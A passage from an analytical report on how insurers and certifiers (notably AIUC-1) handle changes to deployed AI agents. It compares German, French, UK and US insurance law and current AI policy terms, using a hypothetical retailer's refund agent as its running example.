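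*Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*, a Californian case, concerned a clause that turned answers on the insurance application into continuing duties. In late 2013 the records of about 32,500 patients of Cottage, a hospital operator, were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued, and Columbia, the cyber insurer, funded a settlement of $4.125 million while reserving its right to recover the money. In May 2015 it sued Cottage in federal court to do so. The policy excluded losses from any failure to "continuously implement" the procedures and controls that Cottage had listed in its application. Columbia alleged, among other things, that Cottage had failed to apply security patches regularly, to replace default settings, and to reassess its exposure each year and strengthen its controls in response to changes. In July 2015 the court dismissed the case without prejudice, and without deciding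 whether the exclusion applied, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first.

Columbia's clause would have caught the retailer's June change, but a truthfully completed form would not have. A British insurer could not do the same by declaring every answer on the form a warranty, because section 9 of the *Insurance Act 2015* forbids that. It would have to write each safeguard into the policy as a separate term.

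An insurer needs a right to inspect records, interview staff or run its own tests during the policy year to find out whether someone has switched off a safeguard that the policy requires. If the policy makes inspection a mere condition and the policyholder refuses it, the insurer can only claim damages, which it will struggle to quantify. A clause that suspends cover or allows cancellation after a refusal would give the policyholder a much stronger reason to allow the inspection.

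### When the risk rises during the year

The legal systems disagree most about a business that changes its risk halfway through a policy.

| | What the business must do | What the insurer can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Get consent before raising the risk itself; promptly report increases it did not intend or recognised only later | End the contract, charge more or exclude the added risk; refuse or reduce claims, depending on fault |
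| France | Within 15 days of learning of it, declare any new circumstance that raises the risk and makes earlier answers inaccurate | Void the contract if the silence was intentional; otherwise reduce the claim in proportion |
| UK | Nothing under the *Insurance Act 2015*, unless it asks to vary the policy | Use whatever remedy the policy provides, within the limits of sections 10 and 11 |
| US | Usually nothing, unless the policy requires it | Use the policy's remedies; cancel where state law allows |

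Section 23 of the German Act comes closest to requiring outside consent. After applying, the policyholder may not increase the insured risk, or let somebody else increase it, without the insurer's consent. If the policyholder does so intentionally or with gross negligence, the insurer can end the contract at once. For ordinary negligence, the insurer must give a month's notice. It can instead charge a premium that fits the new risk or exclude that risk. If it excludes the risk or raises the premium by more than 10%, the policyholder may end the contract.

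If a loss happens first, the insurer pays nothing after an intentional breach, a reduced amount after gross negligence, and the full amount after ordinary negligence. It must also pay to the extent that the change did not cause the loss or make it larger. Section 27 of the *Insurance Contract Act 2008 (Germany)* exempts trivial increases in risk and those the parties can be taken to have agreed to cover, and a retailer would probably argue that routine model updates are exempt. Under section 32, a policy cannot make these rules worse for the policyholder, although section 210 lifts such limits for large commercial risks.

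Germany's highest civil court considered what "intentional" means in *Versicherung einer Photovoltaikanlage auf einem Scheunendach* (2014), a case about a barn fire. In December 2009 the owner parked a tractor in a barn that held hay and straw, and that afternoon a fire of unknown cause destroyed the barn and the insured solar panels on its roof. A Munich appeal court held that the insurer owed him nothing because he had deliberately increased the risk. The higher court sent the case back. The owner knew about the tractor and the straw, but the insurer could refuse the whole claim only if it proved that he also realised they made a loss more likely. The court noted that intent might be missing where a policyholder wrongly believes that other precautions make up for the danger, or trusts an expert's opinion that the risk has not increased.

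This gives the retailer a good reason to test before it changes anything. A report concluding that the new model is no riskier than the old one would help it show that it did not knowingly raise the risk, and so protect its claim. But the retailer also has a reason to prefer a clean report to a thorough test. A 200-run test that misses a doubled failure rate might help quite a lot in court, although to be paid in full the retailer would still have to prove that relying on such a small test was not grossly negligent. The report would help less with the $500 limit, since a higher limit obviously permits larger losses.

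The court also doubted that parking a tractor once for a few hours counted as an increase in risk, because the increase has to last. Faults in AI systems can be brief and still do damage. Grok's old instructions were live for 16 hours in July 2025, and a German insurer might struggle to treat a lapse that short as an increase in risk.

If a developer redirects a model name to a different model, the risk may rise without any act by the retailer. German law requires the retailer to report such an increase promptly after learning of it. A retailer that never compares the two models may not learn of the increase until customers complain.

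*Article L113-2 of the French Insurance Code* requires notice rather than consent, and the notice can come after the change. The duty also depends on the answers given in the proposal form. Mespoulet-Beauves and colleagues cite a 2018 ruling by France's highest civil court that judges must check whether the new circumstance made an earlier answer inaccurate. A retailer that told its insurer that employees approve every refund over $50 would have to declare the new limit. If the form asked only whether the company used AI in customer service, the answer would still be "yes", and the retailer would not have to declare the change.

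Under *Article L113-8 of the French Insurance Code*, a policyholder's deliberate silence voids the contract even if the hidden fact had nothing to do with the loss. The insurer keeps the premiums, and the policyholder must repay what it received for earlier claims, though injured outsiders keep their compensation. But the insurer must prove that the policyholder acted in bad faith and that the silence affected the insurer's view of the particular risk in dispute.

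An insurer that receives notice can also lose rights if it doesn't act. Under *Article L113-4 of the French Insurance Code*, an insurer that learns of an increased risk can cancel or propose a higher premium, but if it keeps accepting premiums, it can no longer object to the increase. A German insurer has one month after learning of the increase to end the contract. If it doesn't, it must pay for later losses. An insurer that demands notice of every edit to an agent's instructions would have to read and judge each one or risk losing these rights.

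The *Insurance Act 2015* requires a fresh presentation of the risk during the year only when the parties agree to vary the contract, for instance because the retailer wants a higher limit of cover. The presentation then covers only the changes in risk relevant to that variation. American law also relies mostly on the policy's wording. New York's standard fire policy of 1943, which many states copied, relieved the insurer of liability for losses that occurred while the hazard was increased by means within the policyholder's control or knowledge. Some states, including New York for many commercial policies, also let an insurer cancel partway through the year after a substantial increase in risk.

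### Renewal

At renewal the insurer can ask all its questions again. In the UK a renewal is usually a new contract, so the duty of fair presentation applies in full. The retailer therefore has to disclose the $500 limit even if the insurer doesn't ask about it.

An American case shows that an insurer can also use what a business leaves out. In its first application for professional liability cover in 2011, the telecommunications company Call One stated that it knew of no circumstances that might lead to a claim, although it had been failing to collect and remit certain taxes since 2008. In 2018 it left blank a question about whether circumstances had changed. In February 2023 a federal court in Illinois allowed its insurer, Berkley, to pursue rescinding the policy, treating the blank as a misrepresentation when read with the 2011 answer (Wiley, *Insurer Can Rely on Prior Insurance Applications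 in Support of Rescission Claim*). The court later held that Berkley was entitled to rescind, reasoning that any reasonably careful person who learned that Call One was under a tax audit in 2018 would at least have reconsidered the premium (Simpson Thacher, *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations*, 2025).

An insurer could easily adapt that question to ask what has changed in the agent since the last application, and request the approval record and test results for each change. But a retailer that raises its limit a week after renewal would not have to answer it for another 51 weeks, and might also change models twice in that time.

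### The claim

An insurer has its widest access to evidence after a loss, when it is too late to prevent it. German insurers can demand all the information they need to establish what happened and how much they owe, along with any documents the policyholder can reasonably be expected to obtain. For the refund agent, that would include logs, the instructions in force on the day of the loss, the model version and a record of changes to the refund limit.

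Missing records hurt the side with the burden of proof. In the UK, the insurer must show that it would have acted differently if the business had presented the risk fairly, and that any breach was deliberate or reckless. But the business must show, under section 11, that breaking a term could not have increased the risk of the loss. A retailer that kept no record of when it removed the approval step would find that difficult. In Germany, the policyholder must disprove gross negligence. Dated test results and a record of who approved the change may be its best evidence.

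### The three changes under two policies

Suppose the retailer's policy follows English law and covers losses from the refund agent's errors. On the form, the retailer truthfully gave the model version and the $50 limit. Consider two versions of this policy. The first is an ordinary policy that contains no safeguard clause and does not define the agent by its limit. The second adds an invented clause under which the retailer must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the text it receives or its permissions, with test results for the old and new versions. The insurer does not cover losses resulting from the change until it accepts the change in writing.

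| Change | Ordinary policy | Policy with the change-notice clause |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | No notice due before renewal; cover continues | The retailer must test early enough to leave the insurer 30 days; without acceptance, the new model's errors are uninsured |
| Friendlier instructions | The insurer may never hear of them; cover continues | Each rewording needs notice and tests, unless the clause exempts small edits |
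| $500 refund limit | Cover continues, and the insurer bears larger losses at the old premium until renewal | The retailer bears the losses that the higher limit causes until the insurer accepts it |

Under German law the ordinary policy would treat the $500 limit differently, because the retailer needs the insurer's consent for it whether or not the contract mentions changes. In France the retailer would have to declare the limit within 15 days, because its answer on the form is no longer true. Neither country's rule clearly covers the friendlier instructions, because the retailer may honestly believe that they affect only tone and probably never described them on the form.

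The clause also has to fit the developer's timetable. If the old model retires in 60 days, the retailer has at most 30 days to choose and test a replacement before giving notice. A live trial on a tenth of its refund requests would take about 12 of those days, but the trial is itself a change. Unless the clause exempts trials, the retailer would have to either run one without cover for the new model's mistakes or test the model only on invented complaints.

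### Stopping a change or withdrawing money

None of these terms lets the insurer directly stop a change to the agent. Even section 23 of the German Act, which forbids the change without consent, is backed by cancellation, a higher premium, an exclusion or an unpaid claim. The Act classes the duty among the *Obliegenheiten*, obligations that a policyholder must observe to keep its rights but that the insurer generally cannot sue to enforce. In any of the four countries, an insurer could try writing an outright promise not to change the agent into the policy and asking a court to enforce it. The statutes discussed here don't provide for such an order, and by the time an insurer learned of a new refund limit and reached a judge, the agent might have been using it for weeks.

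The insurer can make the retailer carry the risk of the change alone, and some retailers will accept that. Suppose the $500 limit saves $200,000 a year in staff time. At a failure rate of 0.1% on 100,000 refunds, the wrong payments would cost at most $50,000. If its estimate of the failure rate is right, the retailer could go ahead uninsured and still expect to be at least $150,000 better off.

Refusing to cover that one change would not affect the retailer's decision. Cancelling the whole policy might, if a lender or large customer requires the retailer to stay insured, or if the policy also covers a loss the retailer could not survive.

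## What AI underwriters ask for today

AI insurers publish few of their policy terms, and none of the published ones resembles the invented change-notice clause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells the kind of explicit cover that the report urges insurers to offer. The co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of the co-authors endorse every claim.

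An underwriter who doesn't know that the refund agent exists has no reason to ask how the retailer changes it. The retailer can't be sure it is covered either. Errors and omissions policies cover financial losses that a business's mistakes cause to others. In PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2* (2024), a podcast for liability insurers, Alexandra Matthews of the reinsurer Munich Re warned that some of these policies pay only when a technology fails. An AI system that keeps working but makes more errors may not count as failing. If a new model raised the refund agent's error rate from 2% to 4%, the agent would still be running, and the retailer might not be covered for the damage.

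### Exclusions

Some insurers are now preparing to take AI out of their existing policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that American insurers can adopt. Three of its optional endorsements, which are amendments to a policy, carry a January 2026 edition date and exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. Insurance Journal (2026) published Verisk's description of them:

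| Form | Part of the policy | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes claims such as defamation. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The refund agent fits that definition before and after each of the retailer's three changes. The exclusion applies whether the retailer ran 10,000 tests or none, so it gives the retailer no reason to produce evidence. It also matters little for ordinary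 refund errors, which cost money but injure nobody. It would matter if the agent copied other people into an email accusing a customer of fraud, and the customer sued for defamation.

The insurer WR Berkley has an exclusion that is more relevant to the refund agent's everyday mistakes. Insurance Journal reports that this "absolute" exclusion is for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, which summarises a November 2025 Financial Times report. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, reproduces a similar exclusion that lists promises a customer service chatbot allegedly made and claims about a company's inadequate AI procedures. Under that wording,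 the retailer would have to pay for its own defence even if the dispute were about whether it had tested a change properly.

Adding AI to a product that had none is one modification that does affect coverage under a wide exclusion. If the retailer's accounting supplier adds an AI assistant in a routine update, the policy may no longer cover a loss it would have covered a month earlier, even if the retailer never agreed to the update.

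It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, but insurers don't have to use a form once it is approved. AIG filed generative AI exclusions in Illinois and told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement them at this time". In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

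Exclusions may still lead to more scrutiny indirectly, because businesses that buy back the cover they lose would be buying it from insurers that ask about AI. Trout and colleagues cite a prediction by Munich Re's head of AI insurance that businesses will try to do this.

### What insurers ask before naming AI in a policy

Affirmative AI cover names AI losses in the policy. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, and others sell it separately. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on separate policies at $50 million. Underwriters' questions vary a great deal, and few concern changes to the AI system.

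Hopkins suggests seven subjects for a proposal form, including who checks the system's output, what training its users receive, whether clients consented to the use of their data, and how contracts divide liability. None of the seven covers what the business will do when the model or its instructions change. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* cites a form in which Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services. The answer helps to show how much AI a business sells, but a model update would not immediately change the percentage.

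Small customers probably get the lightest review. On the PLUS podcast, Kenneth Carmichael of the insurer CFC said that underwriters can't examine every AI tool a small business uses, so they need confidence that the business understands the risks and has suitable policies. CFC looks more closely at companies that sell AI products, including which sectors they serve and which training techniques they used.

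Munich Re has published the most about its method. It has insured the performance of machine-learning models since 2018, under the name aiSure. Typically a supplier guarantees its customer a level of performance, such as a fraud detector catching 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re covers the compensation if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Munich Re first studies how the company builds the model and looks for weaknesses, including in its "updating and monitoring processes". It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Matthews said on the podcast that consistency mattered more to her team than the initial level of quality. This assessment comes closer than the other questions to covering how a business handles modifications, though Munich Re does it at the outset and not before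 each modification.

The insurer Mosaic sells this type of cover with Munich Re, up to €15 million. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that each policy has its own performance threshold, which the insurer monitors by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes (*Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*).

A threshold can catch the effects of a change that nobody reported. If the retailer's policy paid when fewer than 97% of refund decisions were correct, a bad model update and a bad rewrite of the instructions would both show up in the measurement. The $500 limit might not, because the agent could still decide 97% of cases correctly while each wrong payment cost up to ten times as much. The policy would also pay for the results of a careless update, which creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss,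 unless the insurer can change the terms.

### Published terms on updates

The clearest public wording is linked to Armilla, which sells AI liability cover on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) describes a warranty for businesses that buy AI software. Armilla tests the supplier's model and writes a verification report, and the warranty promises the buyer that the model will perform as the report describes. The buyer pays 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price and can recover at most the model's annual cost. The sample terms exclude losses from the supplier's "modification" of the model if the modification changes performance relative to the report.

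This puts pressure on the buyer, who holds the warranty, even though the supplier makes the change. The buyer can lose coverage because of an update it neither chose nor heard about. Read literally, the exclusion could also apply to a change that improves performance. Armilla would still need evidence that performance had changed, and detecting a small shift could take thousands of test runs.

Armilla's newer product, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, is a much broader liability policy. It offers up to $25 million in total and up to $5 million per model, and its price depends partly on a technical review of each system. In one of Armilla's examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer, and the insurance covers the settlement of the resulting class action, above the deductible and within the limit. Armilla also lists drift, a gradual change in a model's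 performance, as a covered cause of loss. But it has not published any requirement that a policyholder report a model update, retraining or a new permission.

Munich Re has published options for handling model updates, but no contract clause. In its 2024 white paper, *Insuring Generative AI*, the company notes that updates to a foundation model, the general-purpose model under an application, can make the application worse. It lists three possible responses: pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline, adjust the performance threshold, or adjust the fee. It also wants continuous monitoring, and testing on a single specified task.

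| Cover | Check before cover starts | Published terms on later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla warranty, 2024 sample | Tests and a verification report | Excludes supplier modifications that change performance |
| Armilla liability policy | Technical review of each system | Covers drift; no public term on notice, updates or retraining |
| Munich Re, generative AI | Evaluation on a specified task | Options to pause cover, move the threshold or change the fee; no public clause |
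| Mosaic with Munich Re | Past predictions compared with outcomes | Threshold monitored during the policy; no public term on notice |

If Munich Re expects the replacement for a retiring model to be worse, it could use its option to pause cover just as the retailer has to switch. The retailer would therefore have a strong reason to show Munich Re good test results for the replacement early, even though the white paper gives the insurer no say over which model the retailer uses.

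### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer support and sales, announced what it called the first insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories beforehand. The tests imitated known AI failures, such as invented answers and attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. AIUC presents the results as the risk data that insurers need for underwriting.

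The number of tests is respectable, but ElevenLabs did not publish how many the agents failed or how the tests were divided among the categories. If the categories were equal in size, each would have had about 417 tests. Zero failures in a category would then rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.7% under those test conditions. Because the tests were adversarial, that figure is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary calls.

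ElevenLabs's announcement also omits the insurer's name, the coverage limit, the exclusions and what happens to the cover when the agents change. AIUC-1 has its own rules on changes and repeat tests, but the announcement doesn't connect them to the policy. ElevenLabs now advertises a new voice model, Eleven v4, at the top of the same page, but doesn't say there whether the insured agents use it or whether anyone has tested them again.

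An agent that a customer builds on a platform needs separate checks because the customer decides what it may do. ElevenLabs estimates that agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the work towards certification done, and one customer finished the rest in four weeks. If the retailer built its refund agent there, an insurer could not learn from thousands of tests on the platform whether the $500 limit was safe.

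### Customers that demand consent

Some large companies ask their AI suppliers for more than any insurer publicly does. Dawson (2026) describes contracts from Fortune 1000 companies in *Covering AI*, Armilla's newsletter. Common terms bar the supplier from deploying or updating an AI system without the customer's prior written approval, and allow 30 days to review new technology or a new outside AI provider. The supplier must also test its compliance at least once a year and let the customer inspect systems, decision logs and testing programmes until two years after the contract ends. Many of the same contracts require the supplier to buy AI insurance.

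This requires consent from an outside party, the customer. The evidence comes from contracts that Armilla's clients showed it, and Dawson does not say how many there were or how often customers refuse an update. If a developer retired a model with 60 days' notice, a supplier with 50 of these customers would need 50 written approvals in that time, and a single refusal could leave it running two versions or losing a customer. The retailer in the example faces no such demand because its customers are shoppers.

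### The questions one report proposes

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about much more than current forms do. Their proposals cover the agent, the people responsible for it and the controls around it:

| Subject | Proposed questions or evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent | Whether it faces customers, recommends actions or carries them out, works alone or with other agents, and has a narrow or open-ended job |
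| People | Who manages AI risk, what they understand, what powers they have, and their track record |
| Technical controls | Version control and roll-back evidence; filters and fallbacks; the source of training data; monitoring tools; access settings |
| Organisation | Test logs from before release, incident logs, response plans, and rules for reporting near misses |
| Human oversight | When the agent hands a case to a person, how often staff override it, and how the business discloses its use of AI |

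Version control records every version of the software and who changed what. Roll-back evidence shows that the business can return to an earlier version if a change goes wrong. With both, an insurer could tell whether the retailer can find and restore the instructions that were live on a given day. Both are records of the retailer's own conduct, so asking for them on an annual form creates at most a demand for documented approval.

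The retailer can restore last week's instructions or the $50 limit in minutes, but it can't return to a model the developer has shut down. A form might not cover this limit on roll-back. For a forced model change, an underwriter would learn more by asking which other model or group of employees could take over.

One check the report suggests is whether staff know the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up orders, and sends email and money. The rule also helps identify material changes. Giving an email tool to an agent that already reads strangers' messages and private records would take it from two abilities to three, even if the model stayed the same.

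Trout and colleagues consider an annual questionnaire too slow and recommend that insurers encourage or require regular testing. The tests would include performance evaluations, which measure how an agent behaves in expected conditions, and red teaming, in which testers try to break it. For groups of agents, they also recommend chaos testing, in which testers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others contain the fault.

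They also recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the upstream model, such as invented answers, outages and systemic defects. They argue that three developers supply over 80% of the business market, so one defect could cause claims from thousands of policyholders at once. This exclusion would make a forced update riskier for the retailer, because a worse replacement model could produce losses that its AI policy doesn't cover. They acknowledge that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in the customer's configuration. The retailer's records of versions and tests would then help determine who pays.

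### What a change does to the price

The same report gives a schematic formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a loss, probability is the chance of a loss per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The next two factors adjust the price for the system's design and the industry where it is used. The accumulation loading accounts for the risk that one cause produces losses at many policyholders. Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to estimate worst-case severity and performance evaluations to estimate probability.

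Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a paid loss, and each loss costs $5,000. The insurer expects 10 losses a year, costing $50,000 in total. If the other factors are 1 and the margin is 20%, the premium is $50,000 ÷ 0.8, or $62,500.

If a change doubles the failure rate at the start of the policy year, expected losses rise to $100,000, and the same formula gives a premium of $125,000. An insurer that doesn't hear of the change still collects $62,500 and can expect to lose $37,500 before expenses. If the change comes halfway through the year, expected losses are $75,000 and the shortfall is $12,500. A change that doubled the cost of each loss, as a higher payment limit might, would have the same effect.

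The insurer would struggle to detect this by testing for paid losses. By the earlier sample-size formula, showing a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million runs of each version, more than two years of the agent's conversations. The insurer could instead test for wrong decisions, which are more common. If one wrong decision in 100 led to a paid loss, the same rise in losses would mean that wrong decisions had gone from 0.1% to 0.2%, which takes about 23,500 runs per version to show. But the insurer would have to assume that the change hadn't altered the one-in-100 ratio.

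Insurers can also lower the premium in return for evidence. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount on this premium would be $15,625. The 2024 Armilla terms put an assessment fee at $10,000 to $20,000, so the saving would pay for roughly one assessment a year. For the discount to cover a check on every change, a business that changes its agent every month would need much cheaper tests or a larger premium.

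### Reports from the model's developer

Insurers could also get information without waiting for the policyholder to send it. Trout and colleagues propose that developers and cloud companies supply insurers with data on how their customers use AI. For the refund agent, some of the proposed signals would reveal more than others:

| Proposed data | What an insurer might learn |
|---|---|
| Model versions in use | That the retailer has switched models |
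| Structure of the instructions | That the retailer has reorganised them, though perhaps not that it changed one sentence |
| Whether the developer's content filter is on | That the retailer has removed a safeguard |
| Tool calls and high-impact actions | That the agent has begun requesting more payments |
| Summary data on outputs | That a refund agent has started giving, say, financial advice |

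The $500 limit would be the hardest to see, because a developer sees the agent's requests to the payment system but may not see what that system allows. A feed could show a rise in refund requests above $50 without showing whether employees were still approving them.

Most of these signals would also arrive after the change. They could alert an insurer within hours instead of at renewal, but the insurer would still need a policy term that let it act. A retailer might object to its developer sharing details of its business, and the developer could be responsible for faults in the system it reports on. Trout and colleagues describe the feeds as a later stage, after a period of frequent audits, and recommend that insurers begin forming the partnerships. Without them, the insurer has to ask the retailer which model it runs.

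## How a certificate's change-approval rule works

An insurer that doesn't want to question the retailer about every change can ask for a certificate. AIUC-1 is the obvious candidate because it applies to an individual agent, including its tools and instructions, while most better-known certificates apply to the company that runs the agent. AIUC sent the full July 2026 release of the standard to the Financial Stability Board with its consultation response. Each requirement lists controls a business should have and others it may add.

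### The approver works for the business

The main rule on changes is requirement E004, "Assign accountability". A business must document which changes to its AI system need formal review or approval, assign an accountable lead for each, and document the lead's approval with supporting evidence. The requirement's examples of such changes are choosing a model, making material changes to the "meta prompt" (the agent's standing instructions), adding or removing guardrails, and altering the users' workflow. The last example covers other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in test results, though the sentence seems to be missing a word.

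The lead can be any employee, including one from the team that wants the change. Neither AIUC nor the auditor takes part in the decision. The auditor checks afterwards that the list, the names and the records exist. E004 therefore requires documented approval, but it does not require notice or outside consent.

The business's list of changes also determines what it has to test. Requirement C002 calls for internal testing before deployment, with documented results, a risk assessment of any problems and a sign-off, but only for changes "requiring formal review or approval". If the retailer leaves a type of change off its list, it avoids both the approval and the test. This makes the 10% example circular, because the retailer can't know whether a rewrite moved its test results by 10% until it runs the tests, and it doesn't have to run them unless the rewrite is already on the list. A business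 could solve this by automatically testing every edit, as Anthropic now does for Claude Code's system prompt, but the standard doesn't require that.

Requirement E008 adds a quarterly internal review of decisions about system changes and model selection, with the records stored centrally. The review lets the retailer re-examine a hasty approval, though possibly three months after the change went live.

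Code signing would connect the approvals to the software actually running. The business attaches a digital signature to each approved component, and the live system rejects anything unsigned. AIUC-1 lists this as an optional control, so a certified company can keep careful approval records while its live system runs something else. The person who got around xAI's review process in May 2025 did roughly what signing is meant to prevent. Signing would have helped only if it covered the instructions as well as the code, and if that person couldn't sign.

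### When the system changes between tests

AIUC-1 requires third-party experts to test certified agents at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and risks specific to each agent's customers. It also calls for quarterly red teaming. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, a certificate is valid for 12 months if the tests continue, and usually covers specific products rather than a whole company.

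The published requirements don't oblige a business to tell AIUC or the auditor about a change, move the next test earlier, or delay the change until that test. AIUC's contracts with its clients may add such a duty. If they don't, the certificate stays in force until the next test. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms and holds the certificate, acknowledges that passing a test a year ago is weak evidence about the agent running today.

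Suppose the retailer receives its certificate on 1 January, and outside tests follow on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. The retailer raises the refund limit to $500 on 2 April. The agent then handles about 25,000 refunds in the 90 days before the next outside test. The auditor may not read the approval record until the annual reassessment the following January.

The July test may not flag the new limit either. The tool-call tests look for actions beyond the agent's intended scope, which the retailer defines, so an unapproved $400 refund would have been a violation in March but is normal behaviour in July. The standard recommends transaction caps without specifying an amount, so a $500 cap satisfies the control as well as a $50 one. It lists human approval of sensitive tool use as an optional addition. The tests are better suited to checking a new model version, which might invent more facts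 or be vulnerable to more attacks.

If a stricter rule suspended the certificate after every model change until a new audit, some businesses would lose it because of their supplier's timetable. Fin estimates that certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, and a developer may give only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. AIUC could instead require something much lighter than a new audit, such as repeating the technical tests early.

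AIUC has published no remediation procedure or grace period for an agent that fails a quarterly test, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. A customer whose contract requires the certificate therefore can't tell from the standard whether a failure would end certification immediately or only after a chance to fix the problem.

Public listings don't necessarily help either. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, announced that companies could show AIUC-1 certification in its public registry. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), a company that makes customer service agents, gives the standard's version number and a date of 22 July 2025, but not the model version, the certified product or the date of the last test. Ada may have passed every test since then, but an insurer would have to ask. In *What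 to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

### An approval record for the refund agent

If the retailer follows E004 and C002, its file for the three changes might look like this. All the details are invented.

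| | New model version | Friendlier instructions | $500 refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for approval | Model selection | Material change to the meta prompt | Workflow change: employees stop approving refunds of $50 to $500 |
| Accountable lead | Head of software | Head of customer service | Finance director |
| Evidence | 1,200 test complaints per version: 24 wrong decisions on the old model, 27 on the new | 200 per version: 4 wrong decisions before, 8 after; "no significant difference" | 300 past claims of $50 to $500, replayed: the agent would have wrongly paid 6 |
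| Known risks | May not mention a failed order lookup; instruction added | Customers may not understand refusals | Larger loss per mistake; may attract fraud |
| Approved | 2 March | 16 March | 1 April |
| Live | 9 March | 17 March | 2 April |
| Way back | Old model until it retires on 30 April, then employees | Restore the old text | Reset the limit to $50 |

An auditor can check more than the file. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 audits, reports that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. They could confirm that each lead signed before the change went live, that the test results exist, and that the payment system's limit on the day of the audit is $500. The auditor would probably conclude that the retailer meets E004, which doesn't set a minimum number of test runs or a maximum error rate.

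That conclusion would not mean the changes were safe. E004 lets the head of customer service rely on the 200-run comparison to test the instructions, and that comparison usually misses a doubled failure rate.

The evidence for the refund limit has a similar weakness. Six wrong payments in 300 is 2%, but the true rate could be slightly above 4%. If 10,000 refunds a year fall between $50 and $500, wrong payments at a 2% rate would cost at most $100,000 a year, half of the $200,000 the retailer expects to save in staff time. At 4.3%, they could cost up to $215,000, more than the whole saving. The finance director, whose budget benefits from the saving, decided that 300 claims were enough.

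The auditor also can't tell from three approval records that the retailer made only three changes. To find others, the auditor has to start from the system's history, list every change to the code, instructions and payment settings, and look for an approval matching each one. Starting from the approvals would show only the changes that someone recorded.

Even that method works only if changes leave a trace. If a developer redirects a model name to a different model, the retailer's change history may not record it, because nobody at the retailer selected a model. Someone with administrator access might also raise the limit for a weekend and then edit the log. AIUC-1 requires businesses to keep activity logs, but tamper-evident logs are optional.

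An insurer that receives only the certificate sees none of this. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous evaluations can be of little use if a company reports them selectively or obscurely, and they propose publishing each evaluation's context alongside its results. For the refund agent, the most useful context would be the number of test runs and the job title of the person who accepted them. If the certifier's report leaves those out, the insurer can still ask the retailer for the approval records.

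### AIUC's longer list for financial institutions

AIUC proposed a wider range of triggers to the Financial Stability Board than its own standard gives as examples. The Board was consulting on voluntary sound practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions, so the retailer would not be subject to them. In its response, AIUC asked the Board to define material change and listed changes that should prompt a reassessment:

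| Proposed to the Board | Nearest example in E004 |
|---|---|
| Model, version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | Model selection |
| System prompts, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | Meta prompt; adding or removing guardrails |
| Data sources, data rights, sensitivity or the mix of live data | None |
| Tools, connected systems, code execution or external communications | None |
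| Identities, credentials, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | None |
| Memory, autonomy, planning horizon, delegation or work with other agents | None |
| Monitoring, logging, incident response, recovery or human oversight | None |
| Hosting, deployment environment, supply chain or a critical supplier | None |
| Scale, geography, customers, business line or intended use | Users' workflow, in part |
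| New threats, incidents, declining performance or newly found capabilities | 10% shift in test results, in part |

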